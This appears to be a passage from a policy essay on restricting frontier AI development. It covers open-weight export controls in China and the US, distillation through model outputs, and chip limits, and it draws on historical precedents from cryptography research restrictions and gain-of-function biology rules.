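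China has gone further in 2026, and its decisions matter more because most of the strongest open models are Chinese. In July, officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the best models, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The same month, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two.

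In October China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. The draft would restrict transferring the technology or installing it on servers abroad, but not foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a website or app, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Days later, an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas.

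This is almost the reverse of the American order of June 2026, which cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models that nobody could download. The Chinese approach is closer to what a prohibition would need, because it lets officials refuse a release before the weights leave the country. So far Beijing has allowed the releases, and its purpose is to control valuable technology. But if China joined an agreement like MIRI's, it would already have a registration procedure to build on, while the United States would have to create one.

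### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can distill a model's abilities from its answers even if the weights stay private. MeriTalk reports that the White House accused China in April 2026 of doing this on an industrial scale. The House committees write that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models.

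Proving that a particular model was distilled from another is harder. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, did not respond to Axios' request for comment. Similar answers from two models are weak evidence of distillation, because any developer that trains on recent web pages will pick up a lot of text written by other companies' models.

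A compute threshold would hardly ever catch distillation. Suppose a developer collects 50,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each and trains a model with 37 billion active parameters on them:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^8) ≈ 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP

That is about 1 percent of the compute that MIRI would let anyone use without permission, and 16 H100s running at half their peak speed could supply it in four hours.

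The company that runs the original model is better placed to prevent copying. It can verify its customers' identities, limit how much each can ask, hide the model's intermediate reasoning and look for accounts that ask suspiciously systematic questions. It can also exchange information with competitors, and the House committees recommend sharing information about such threats. These measures make copying harder, but a patient developer can still pass as many ordinary customers by spreading its questions across many accounts.

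A ban would reduce the problem in one respect, because distillation needs a teacher model and the student usually ends up somewhat weaker, so nobody could distill a superintelligence unless someone had already built one. The danger is greater just below the forbidden level. If a company sold access to a model that could do most AI research, a competitor might pass part of that ability to an open model without anyone deciding to release the original. Regulators would then have to limit who could query the most capable models as well as who could download them. They could restrict access to identified customers with a clear need, or allow such models to be used only inside the company, under inspection.

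### What control of chips still adds

Published weights do nothing until somebody runs them, so governments would still have some control through hardware. The amount of control depends on how many copies of a model a dangerous project would need to run.

An attack on a computer network may need little computing power. In AISI's tests, a simulated attack that used 100 million tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Limits on large clusters won't prevent attacks this cheap. Over a few days in late September and early October 2026, somebody broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source Chinese tool for probing network security, powered by a DeepSeek model. The remedy for such attacks is better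 defence. AISI notes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organisations to invest in basic security and in defences that use AI.

Building a superintelligence would probably take far more than 16 chips. If the work required thousands of AI researchers running experiments at once, someone with only 16 would be at a great disadvantage. A company with 100,000 H100s can run more than 6,000 times as many copies of the same model, though it would need additional chips for the experiments. Inspectors can find clusters that large, so a ban that kept them under supervision would still slow any secret project that relied on downloaded weights.

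A limit on the total memory of an unmonitored cluster, which Barnett suggests for other reasons, would also make the largest open models awkward to run outside inspected facilities. Kimi K3, for example, has roughly 2.2 trillion parameters, judging by the comparison with GLM-5.3 in Interconnects. At one byte per parameter, its weights would not fit on 16 H100s, and at half a byte they would leave little memory for anything else. But developers keep making smaller models that do the same work, and if Epoch AI's estimate still holds, such a limit would protect against a given ability for about a year.

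Chip controls would also depend on stopping chip smuggling. *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) treats both smuggling and distillation as ways for Chinese developers to catch up. A developer that uses distillation to copy abilities from a private model needs fewer chips for training and can use the ones it has to run the resulting model.

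Over a long ban, the supply of unmonitored AI chips should shrink as old chips fail and the coalition tracks their replacements. But released weights don't wear out, and ordinary computers would remain on sale. Limited access to chips would protect longest against projects that need thousands of them at once, provided nobody published ways to do the same work with only a few.

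## How governments tried to restrict cryptography research

A prohibition that depends on nobody publishing better methods needs a lawful way to stop publication. From about 1970 to 2000, British and American officials looked for a lawful way to restrict cryptography research, trying classification, legal warnings, patent secrecy orders, pressure on research grants, voluntary review and export licences. Much of what they wanted to control was a few pages of mathematics or code, as many improvements in AI training are.

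### A secret discovery that outsiders repeated

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to send each other coded messages first had to share a secret key, perhaps by courier. Public-key cryptography removed that need. In one version, the two people openly agree on a large prime number p and a smaller number g. Each then picks a private number, a or b, and sends the other only the result of a calculation:

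first person sends A = g^a mod p

second person sends B = g^b mod p

shared key = B^a mod p = A^b mod p

"Mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p. If p is 23, g is 5 and the private numbers are 6 and 15, the two people send 8 and 19, and both compute the key 2. An eavesdropper could find the private numbers by trying each possibility when p is 23, but not when p is a well-chosen prime with many hundreds of digits.

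According to The Aperiodical, a mathematics blog, James Ellis of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ wrote two papers in 1970 on whether encryption could work without a shared secret. Over the next few years his colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods, and GCHQ kept all of it secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the general idea and the key exchange above. A year later Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT announced RSA, an encryption method that Cocks had found about four years earlier.

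Diffie and Hellman knew nothing of the British work, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. GCHQ did not disclose that work until December 1997, when it posted online the first of six papers written between 1970 and 1987. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention.

GCHQ kept its papers secret for 27 years, but the idea became public after only about six because classification could not stop Stanford researchers who had never seen the papers from working on the same problem. They had their own reason to do so, since Hellman could see in the mid-1970s that computers and communications were merging and that businesses would need encryption, according to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014).

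The academics also saw more uses for the discovery. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, writes that the British did not see it as a solution to the problem of distributing keys and did not think of digital signatures, which let a reader check who wrote a message.

A single case can't show how often outsiders rediscover a secret method. Known cases also overrepresent rediscovery, because a method that nobody has rediscovered may still be secret.

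### A warning letter and two secrecy orders

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), of which he was a member and which had published Hellman's papers. He warned that publishing and presenting work on encryption could break arms export law, which treated cryptography as a munition. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters found that he worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ. According to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), a history written for the National Academies, a Senate committee later concluded that he had acted on his own initiative.

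Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal. He told Hellman that the university would defend him in court but could not go to jail for him. At an IEEE symposium that October, Hellman presented the papers of two graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, because the university would have found it harder to justify paying a student's legal bills than his. The students stood beside him on the stage. The government did nothing. It was already late to act, since *Scientific American* had described RSA in August and 7,000 readers had written to MIT for the technical report.

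Hellman had earlier tried to avoid a conflict by asking the NSA which topics to stay away from, but its staff would not tell him, so he could not know which research would cause one. A list of forbidden topics would presumably have been useful to foreign codebreakers too.

The government then turned to a clearer legal power, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the Patent Office forbid an applicant to disclose an invention. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received such an order in 1978, six months after the university applied for a patent on his encryption device. He faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he described its principles to anyone but federal agents. Wallerstein notes that the Patent Office gave no reason, no end date and no route of appeal. Carl Nicolai and two other engineers in Seattle also received an order, covering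 a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell.

Both cases caused an uproar in the press. The government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and Nicolai's in October.

The NSA had been divided over Nicolai from the start. A reader's comment on Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021) quotes an internal history. The agency's research and communications security staff opposed an order, while the eavesdropping side wanted one. One senior official argued that it was "too late to try to close the door" because so many similar systems were already public. Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, who had become director on the day Meyer dated his letter, chose to "err on the side of national security".

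Secrecy orders remained in use afterwards. The same commenter cites a Federation of American Scientists count of 5,915 in effect at the end of the 2020 fiscal year. The orders are effective against inventors who want a patent, because those inventors have to submit their work to the government and wait for an answer, but someone who publishes without applying for a patent never goes through that process.

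### Control through research grants

Most academic cryptographers needed public money, which gave the NSA another way to influence them. From 1977, the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of basic science, sent cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment. The NSF kept the right to ignore any objection the NSA did not explain.

The NSA missed the most important case in this review when it approved a grant application from Rivest, who used the grant to develop RSA. According to an agency history quoted by Stanford Magazine, the proposal's wording "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". Rivest may not have foreseen RSA either, since researchers apply for grants before they have results.

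In 1980 Inman objected to new proposals from Adleman and Rivest and suggested that the NSA might fund the work instead. Adleman protested because he feared that his results would be classified. The NSF paid for his research but required him to submit any potentially classifiable results before publication and wait up to 60 days for a decision. MIT refused the same wording for Rivest, who got his grant in September 1981 after the university and the NSF negotiated a milder version.

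### The "born secret" rule and the hydrogen bomb

An internal NSA panel gave Inman three options: do nothing, seek a new law, or ask researchers to cooperate voluntarily. He first sought a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act. The NSA history calls the bill "dead on arrival", because Congress wanted to free American business from Pentagon restrictions and the Carter administration wanted to protect academic freedom.

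The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 goes much further than ordinary classification by restricting all data on the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, whoever produces it, until the government releases it. MIRI's drafters cite this "born secret" rule as a precedent for their research ban.

The main court test came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced this together from public sources and interviews. In *United States v. The Progressive*, a federal judge in Wisconsin issued a preliminary injunction against publication. Six months later, before the appeals court had ruled, a Madison newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article that November.

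No appeals court therefore decided whether the government may apply the "born secret" rule to a private citizen's own work. But the injunction shows that a judge may stop publication when a statute plainly covers the material and the feared harm is thermonuclear war. It also shows that an order against one publisher achieves little once others have the information. Governments can back up nuclear secrecy with controls on uranium, but using an encryption method requires only a computer.

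### Voluntary review

Without a new law, Inman appealed to researchers directly. In 1979 he warned that unrestrained public discussion posed a "very real and critical danger" to signals intelligence. Teaching slides from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reproduce the passage.

The American Council on Education then set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. The group considered and rejected compulsory review of every paper on cryptography, partly because its members, none of whom had asked for a security clearance, could not judge how much secrecy the country needed.

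In 1981 they proposed a voluntary trial. Authors would send a paper to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal, and the agency would quickly return it with any requests for changes or delay, explaining them as far as possible. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Nobody had to take part or follow the advice. Davida, the only dissenter, argued that basic research was hard to separate from knowledge useful in real systems and that a voluntary scheme might become compulsory.

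By the time Wallerstein wrote in 1982, the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It thought two affected national security, and in both cases the authors and the agency reached a solution that satisfied everyone. The whole field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 was a sizable share.

The scheme caused little trouble, but that isn't evidence that it protected much. An author with an important result had the most to lose by delaying it and was free not to submit it for review. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper would avoid review this way and do serious damage. It also disliked learning of a paper only when a journal did.

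Wallerstein lists several conditions that made cryptography unusually easy to review. The field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another. The reviewing agency used cryptography itself and understood it well, and few papers threatened its work. The scheme lasted about ten years. Inman told Stanford Magazine that it "fell apart" because uses for cryptography had multiplied.

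Voluntary restraint also relies on scientists to judge their own work honestly. Hellman still thinks he was mostly right to publish, but how he decided has troubled him. He recalled thinking that he would never have more influence on society, and that he should forget about what was right. Years later he watched a film about the Manhattan Project, recognised the same habit of deciding first and justifying afterwards, and vowed not to do it again.

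### Export licences and the internet

By the 1990s the main tool was the export licence. The rules covered technical information as well as machines, and officials sometimes applied them to scientific meetings inside the United States because foreigners might attend, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Putting a program on the internet counted as an export if people abroad could download it, so anyone who wanted to publish one online in effect needed an export licence.

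In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email. Copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for several years and closed the case in 1996 without charging him, so no court ruled on whether he had committed a crime. Three other Americans sued the government.

Phil Karn, an engineer, tested the export rules by asking the State Department whether he could export Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which printed the source code of several strong ciphers. He then asked about a floppy disk containing the same code. Officials allowed the book but classified the disk as a munition.

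Karn sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia and lost (*Karn v. US Dept. of State*, 1996). Judge Charles Richey assumed that the code was speech but found that the government was regulating what the code did, not what it expressed. He therefore applied a lenient test, under which a rule can stand if it serves a substantial interest and restricts speech no more than necessary. Karn argued that the same code was already available abroad, but Richey called this a disagreement with the president's foreign policy and refused to examine it.

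Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, had a stronger free-speech case because he wanted to publish his own research. The government required licences for encryption programs but not for hash functions, which turn any input into a short, fixed-length output. Bernstein considered the distinction absurd and wrote Snuffle, a program of less than four printed pages that turned a hash function into an encryption system. The State Department told him that he needed a licence for the code, a set of instructions in English and his academic paper, though it dropped the requirement for the paper in 1995.

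The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Bernstein in 1996 and again in 1997. A Ninth Circuit panel upheld the second ruling by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, as economists use graphs, so a rule that made them get permission before publishing it was a prior restraint, meaning a government order that forbids publication in advance. American courts are more suspicious of prior restraints than of punishment after publication.

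The panel objected to the design of this scheme, without holding that the government could never license code. The only standard for refusing a licence was whether officials thought an export might harm national security or foreign policy. Officials had 90 days to decide, but could avoid the deadline by referring a case to the president. Applicants could not appeal to a court.

The judges also mentioned a narrow exception for publications that would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation, and cited the *Progressive* case. The government had not argued that Snuffle fell within this exception. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a tool for running a computer and that exporting it was closer to conduct than to speech.

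Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. A district judge held that such code was too functional for constitutional protection, but the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley* (2000). The court compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. It held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should consider what the code does when they decide how far the government may restrict it. National security could outweigh free speech if the government showed that the harm was real and that the restriction would reduce it. The evidence before the court did not settle whether national security outweighed free speech in this case.

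### What the rulings left behind

| Ruling | Holding | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Karn, district court, 1996 | The export rule was valid even if the code was speech | The appeals court sent the case back in 1997 without deciding the constitutional question. Karn let it end as moot in 2000. |
| Bernstein, district court, 1996 and 1997 | Source code is speech, and the State and Commerce Department rules were both prior restraints | District rulings do not bind other courts, and the government replaced the rules. |
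| Bernstein, appeals panel, May 1999 | Licensing encryption source code in this way was an unconstitutional prior restraint | The full court withdrew the opinion in September 1999 and never reheard the case. |
| Junger, district court, 1998 | Encryption source code is too functional for protection | The appeals court reversed it in 2000. |
| Junger, appeals court, 2000 | The First Amendment protects source code, subject to a balance with national security | It is precedent in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, but it did not decide whether the export rules were valid. |

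The government repeatedly changed its rules before a higher court could rule on them. In December 1996, President Clinton moved regulation of civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The D.C. Circuit cited this change as its reason for returning *Philip R. Karn, Jr. v. U.S. Department of State* (1997) to the lower court, in an unpublished order that lawyers could not cite as precedent. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), a majority of the Ninth Circuit's judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel, and the court withdrew the original panel's opinion.

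New rules that took effect on 14 January 2000 let people export publicly available source code almost freely. The appeals court dismissed the Bernstein case that April and sent it back to the district judge, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Karn wrote in *The Applied Cryptography Case* (2000) that he had got everything he wanted "for all practical purposes", though he had not won in court.

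Bernstein thought the new rules were still too burdensome and continued his lawsuit. In 2002 a government lawyer assured the judge that officials would not enforce several parts of the rules, and did not want researchers at conferences to send an email every time they changed an algorithm. The judge dismissed the case in 2003 because Bernstein no longer faced a concrete threat. In *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), the law professor Michael Froomkin writes that the government loosened its rules whenever a court seemed about to strike them down. The government lost the policy this way but preserved its legal position for a future dispute.

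### Whether model weights are speech

That dispute has now reached AI, where *The Open Weight Paradox*, a LessWrong post, overstates how strongly courts have protected code. The post says that courts have consistently treated code as protected speech and that restraints on publishing it face strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. But Karn lost under a lenient test, the best-known Bernstein opinion has no legal force, and the Junger court called for intermediate scrutiny.

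Weights are also further from ordinary language than source code is. An essay in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that the reasoning in Bernstein does not extend to weights, because people use source code to explain ideas, while weights serve only as instructions to a machine. The Bernstein panel lent this view some support by stressing that source code is text for human readers and expressly leaving open the status of object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs directly.

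The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigned against the encryption rules in the 1990s, disagrees. It argues that code is still speech and that export controls on language models would deprive activists and ordinary users of tools they need to express themselves. A researcher could add that scientists study weights to learn how a model represents ideas, and that publishing them is the most exact way to report a result. That argument is reasonable for a small research model, but harder to make when nearly everyone who downloads the weights wants to run the model rather than study it.

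A court that followed Lawfare could uphold a ban on publishing dangerous weights without letting the government ban papers. The Bernstein panel considered the English instructions for Snuffle even closer to the core of free speech than the code, so a written account of a training method has a much better claim to protection than a model trained with it.

If weights did count as speech, courts might still uphold a licensing law. It would need specific criteria rather than a general appeal to national security, a short deadline that officials could not extend, and quick review by a judge. The government might also have to go to court and prove its case, though judges disagree about when this is required. These safeguards would avoid the defects that the Bernstein panel found, but the government would still have to show that the models were dangerous and that stopping one publisher would help.

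The June 2026 order that cut off foreign users from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has made these questions urgent. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that the export regulations exempt widely published software, an exception that reflects First Amendment values, and expresses doubt that giving a foreigner access to a model counts as an export. Dean Ball, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, called First Amendment questions the most important legal questions in AI. He wants lawyers to find better test cases and stop relying on the slogan that code is speech.

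### Failure or delay

If the restrictions on cryptography were meant to keep ideas from spreading, they failed. Hellman's group gave its talks, RSA reached thousands of readers by post, and the government dropped both disputed secrecy orders within months. This happened even though the field had only a few dozen researchers and faced an expert agency that cared a great deal about the outcome. The distinction between books and disks in the export rules failed too. In 1997 volunteers in Europe rebuilt PGP by scanning printed copies of its source code, which were legal to export.

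Officials had more success with products. A company that sells equipment needs standards, customers and export licences, and the NSA could influence all three. In the 1970s it tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key of the Data Encryption Standard from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys a codebreaker has to try, so the compromise made a search 256 times easier, and 48 bits would have made it about 65,000 times easier. Banks and businesses went on to use the standard for decades. Inman publicly denied any tampering in 1979, but Stanford Magazine calls his denial misleading in light of documents declassified since.

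Export rules pushed companies toward even weaker systems. For much of the 1990s, American firms could easily export mass-market software only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. A hundred computers that each tested a million keys a second could try every 40-bit key in about three hours, but they would need 23 years to try every 56-bit key.

European firms had similar incentives, because Western allies coordinated their controls. According to the commenter on Schneier's blog, Philips bought the maker of a Dutch pocket device for sending encrypted messages by telephone and replaced its standard cipher with a weaker one. A journalist has claimed that the NSA ordered the change, but the commenter thinks Philips may simply have made it because a device that offered only modest privacy was easier to sell abroad.

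It is hard to establish how long these restrictions delayed strong encryption, because few people wanted it at first. Inman recalled that foreign governments and companies adopted the new methods much more slowly than he had feared: "You had a supply but no demand for it." Hellman adds that even people who use strong encryption often make mistakes that let an intelligence agency read their messages. The restrictions may therefore have done little to slow the spread of encryption in the 1980s. They probably mattered more after the web created mass demand in the mid-1990s, which would mean they delayed strong encryption for ordinary users by several years.

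The delay also harmed the country that imposed it. Wallerstein noted in 1982 that too much secrecy could leave American businesses open to sabotage of their data. Inman, who had tried to slow the field, told Stanford Magazine that he would now ask how quickly researchers could get good encryption to companies, and mentioned the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter. Weak encryption also remained in use after the rules that produced it had ended. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted 1990s export-grade keys, and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them.

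## How governments tried to restrict gain-of-function research

Governments had more ways to restrict gain-of-function research than cryptography, because altering a dangerous virus takes a laboratory, trained staff and usually a grant. Like the National Security Agency, they still focused first on scientists who were about to publish.

### Two papers on bird flu

*Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* reports that by January 2012, doctors had confirmed 577 human cases of H5N1 bird flu, and 340 of those patients had died. It also reports that some virologists thought these figures greatly overstated the death rate because people with mild infections never reached a hospital. Nobody disputed that the virus had not yet spread steadily from person to person.

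Two teams with US government funding had just produced altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. Until then, scientists had not known whether H5N1 could adapt to mammals in this way. Ron Fouchier, of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, described his team's work at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and sent a paper to *Science*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, sent his team's paper to *Nature*.

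The papers went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government on research that others could misuse. It could not stop publication. In December 2011 it voted unanimously to recommend that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. Publicly funded results had never before been withheld at that stage because of possible misuse, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*.

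A month later Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, then extended the halt to a year. Scientists rarely give up work voluntarily for that long, and the pause gave American officials time to write rules. But the same scientists decided when to end it. Epstein (2025) records in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that three leading flu researchers called for a restart when the conditions they had in mind "have been met in some countries".

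The NSABB met again in March 2012, after Kawaoka and Fouchier had revised their papers and the World Health Organization had held its own meeting on them. According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some further scientific corrections. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

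### Why partial publication failed

Under the December plan, the journals would print the main findings and authorised researchers would receive the rest. No system existed for deciding which laboratories and health ministries qualified, sending them the material securely, and stopping them from passing it on. The board called the need for such a system critical, and the six dissenters agreed, but many of the obstacles were legal ones that a panel of scientists could not remove in three months.

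Without that system, a shortened paper would also have kept the details from health officials in countries where H5N1 was circulating. The majority feared that the United States would appear to hoard information that could save lives, and that other governments would cooperate less on flu monitoring as a result.

Removing details from the papers might not have protected much either. Fouchier had already announced the result, and the board observed that both teams had used well-known techniques. The two laboratories had also reached the same general conclusion through different experiments. This suggests that a third could have done the same, much as Diffie and Hellman independently made a discovery that GCHQ had kept secret.

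Most board members supported publication because they thought the revised papers did not describe a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between mammals. They also said that any information that would enable someone to make such a virus should not be published. The minority concluded that Fouchier's manuscript did enable misuse in the near term. The 18 specialists had a classified briefing and could question the authors, but they could not agree on what one paper would allow a reader to do. Any rule that has officials judge finished manuscripts will depend on judgments like these.

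### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government had more power than the American board. European rules require a licence to send certain dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, outside the European Union. The rules cover samples of listed pathogens and technical information about them. Dutch officials decided that sending Fouchier's manuscript to *Science*, an American journal, was an export.

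Fouchier applied for the licence under protest in April 2012 and received it the same month. Erasmus Medical Center then argued in court that he had never needed one, because the rules exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. A district court in Haarlem ruled in September 2013 that neither exemption covered the paper. In July 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam set that ruling aside on procedural grounds, without deciding whether a scientist needs permission to publish a method.

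In the H5N1 affair, only export law could have made publication illegal. It delayed the paper by a few weeks at most, because the government was willing to grant the licence. The courts left the main legal question open, as American courts did in the encryption cases.

### A withheld toxin and a rebuilt virus

Authors can also choose to withhold details. In October 2013 scientists at California's public health department reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism, in a sample from a sick infant. No antitoxin was known to work against it, so they consulted federal agencies and, with the journal's agreement, left the gene sequence out of their two papers in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases*.

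Partial publication worked this time because only one laboratory had the strain and the secrecy was clearly meant to end once there was an effective treatment. Neither was true of H5N1. Federal scientists later tested the toxin, found that an existing antitoxin neutralised it, and identified it as a hybrid of known types. The sequence was public by 2015. But while it was secret, other researchers could not check the claim that the toxin was a new type, so the secrecy probably helped prolong a mistaken alarm.

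A team led by David Evans at the University of Alberta used synthetic DNA to rebuild horsepox, a smallpox relative thought to be extinct in nature. Tonix, an American drug company that hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine, paid for the work. Critics objected that the paper would make it easier to recreate smallpox, which the world had spent decades eradicating. Two leading journals declined the paper. *PLOS ONE* had a committee examine it for possible misuse, and published it in January 2018 after the committee judged that the benefits outweighed the risks.

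American funding rules did not apply, because the money was private and the laboratory was in Canada. Two journals refused the paper, which delayed it but could not keep it out of print. Journals can reliably withhold a result only if all of them refuse it, and authors can now post a manuscript online without a journal.

### From publication to funding

The board concluded in 2012 that officials should find dangerous projects early in the research, long before a manuscript exists. Washington was already moving that way. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* notes that the government had published a new policy on federally funded research the day before the board announced its reversal. Six more rules or orders followed:

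| Date | Research covered | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Work with any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins that could have any of seven effects | The funding agency weighs the risks and may refuse |
| February 2013 | Making H5N1 transmissible among mammals through the air (H7N9 flu added in August) | The health department must approve the project |
| October 2014 | Making influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible in mammals | Funding pause |
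| December 2017 | Creating or using enhanced potential pandemic pathogens | The health department reviews the project |
| May 2024 | A wider range of dual-use research, with special rules for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential | Review before funding |
| May 2025 | "Dangerous gain-of-function research" | Suspension of funding |
| July 2026 | Work with any biological agent that could have any of seven outcomes and seriously harm society | Funding ban |

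Control through grants has a large practical advantage over control through journals, because a laboratory that loses its funding usually can't do the experiment and so has nothing to publish. Researchers also have to describe the work to the funding agency in advance, and they can't easily do without its money the way an inventor can do without a patent.

The 2013 framework set seven mandatory conditions. The first was that the altered virus could arise through natural evolution. Epstein, a biosecurity specialist at RAND, considers this the most important and calls it the "No Blue Sky" principle. Research on a pathogen that would never appear in nature prepares the world for a disease that could only come from the research. Among the other conditions, the research had to address an important public health question, and there had to be no safer way to answer it.

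In 2014 federal laboratories had a series of accidents. Staff shipped live anthrax that they should have killed first, found forgotten vials of smallpox, and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. The accidents showed that even the best-equipped laboratories made serious mistakes, although none involved a virus that scientists had made more dangerous. That October, the White House stopped funding for work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible. Agency heads could exempt projects that were urgently necessary for public health or national security.

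The pause initially stopped 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later exempted ten. It lasted more than three years, during which the government held two international symposia and commissioned a risk-benefit study. The pause restrained government-funded work much more than the journals or the biosecurity board had.

The review system that replaced the funding pause in December 2017 restricted much less research. NIH staff decided which proposals to send to the health department, and by early 2023 the department had reviewed only three. The number may have been low because research that needed review was rare, or because the staff interpreted the rule narrowly. Outsiders couldn't tell which, because they couldn't see the proposals the staff didn't send.

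A dispute in October 2022, five years after the framework took effect, gave some support to the second explanation. Researchers at Boston University had combined parts of two variants of the Covid virus to learn why one caused milder disease. The dispute was over whether they should have told their funders beforehand, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Debate erupts over necessity of ‘risky’ viral research*. The university maintained that it had no duty to tell them, and its main funder disagreed.

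### How much danger and how much benefit

Supporters of this research argue that it shows health agencies which changes in a wild virus to look for, which could help them choose vaccine strains and build stockpiles before an outbreak. In 2014 a group called Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, added that the benefits are hard to predict because the results are often unexpected.

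The six dissenters on the board in 2012 doubted that a list of laboratory mutations would be useful in practice. They thought a virus might evolve differently in nature, so the list could distract people from more important mutations. They also thought flu monitoring was too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

Both sides estimated the risk. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of work on such flu viruses in one laboratory carried a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of starting a pandemic. They multiplied this by the likely deaths and got between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory per year. Fouchier replied with a calculation based on his own laboratory's precautions and put the risk at less than one pandemic in 33 billion years.

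Even Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure amounts to one pandemic in 10,000 years, a rate more than three million times Fouchier's. The estimates differ so much because the two sides disagreed about which accidents were relevant. Lipsitch and Inglesby used records of infections in high-security laboratories generally, while Fouchier assumed that his extra safeguards would each work and rarely fail together. The general record seems the better guide for a policy that covers many laboratories, especially after the accidents of 2014. But neither estimate is based on direct experience, since no such virus is known to have escaped.

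The Covid pandemic made the argument over gain-of-function research more important but did not settle it. Some people believe the virus came from a laboratory, while others think the evidence points to infected animals. The pandemic and concern about American-funded studies of bat viruses in Wuhan led to the next round of rules, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

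### From review to prohibition

The May 2024 policy covered more experiments than its predecessors but fewer than officials had first proposed. Lipsitch, who had long wanted tighter control, gave it an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024) of the *New York Times*. He found it clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the public would not get details of the risky projects. Epstein objects that the policy dropped the No Blue Sky principle, so officials could now approve a pathogen that nature would never produce if they judged the benefits large enough.

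The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order to replace it. The order required agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and to end funding for this research in countries such as China. Researchers who broke the rules could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years.

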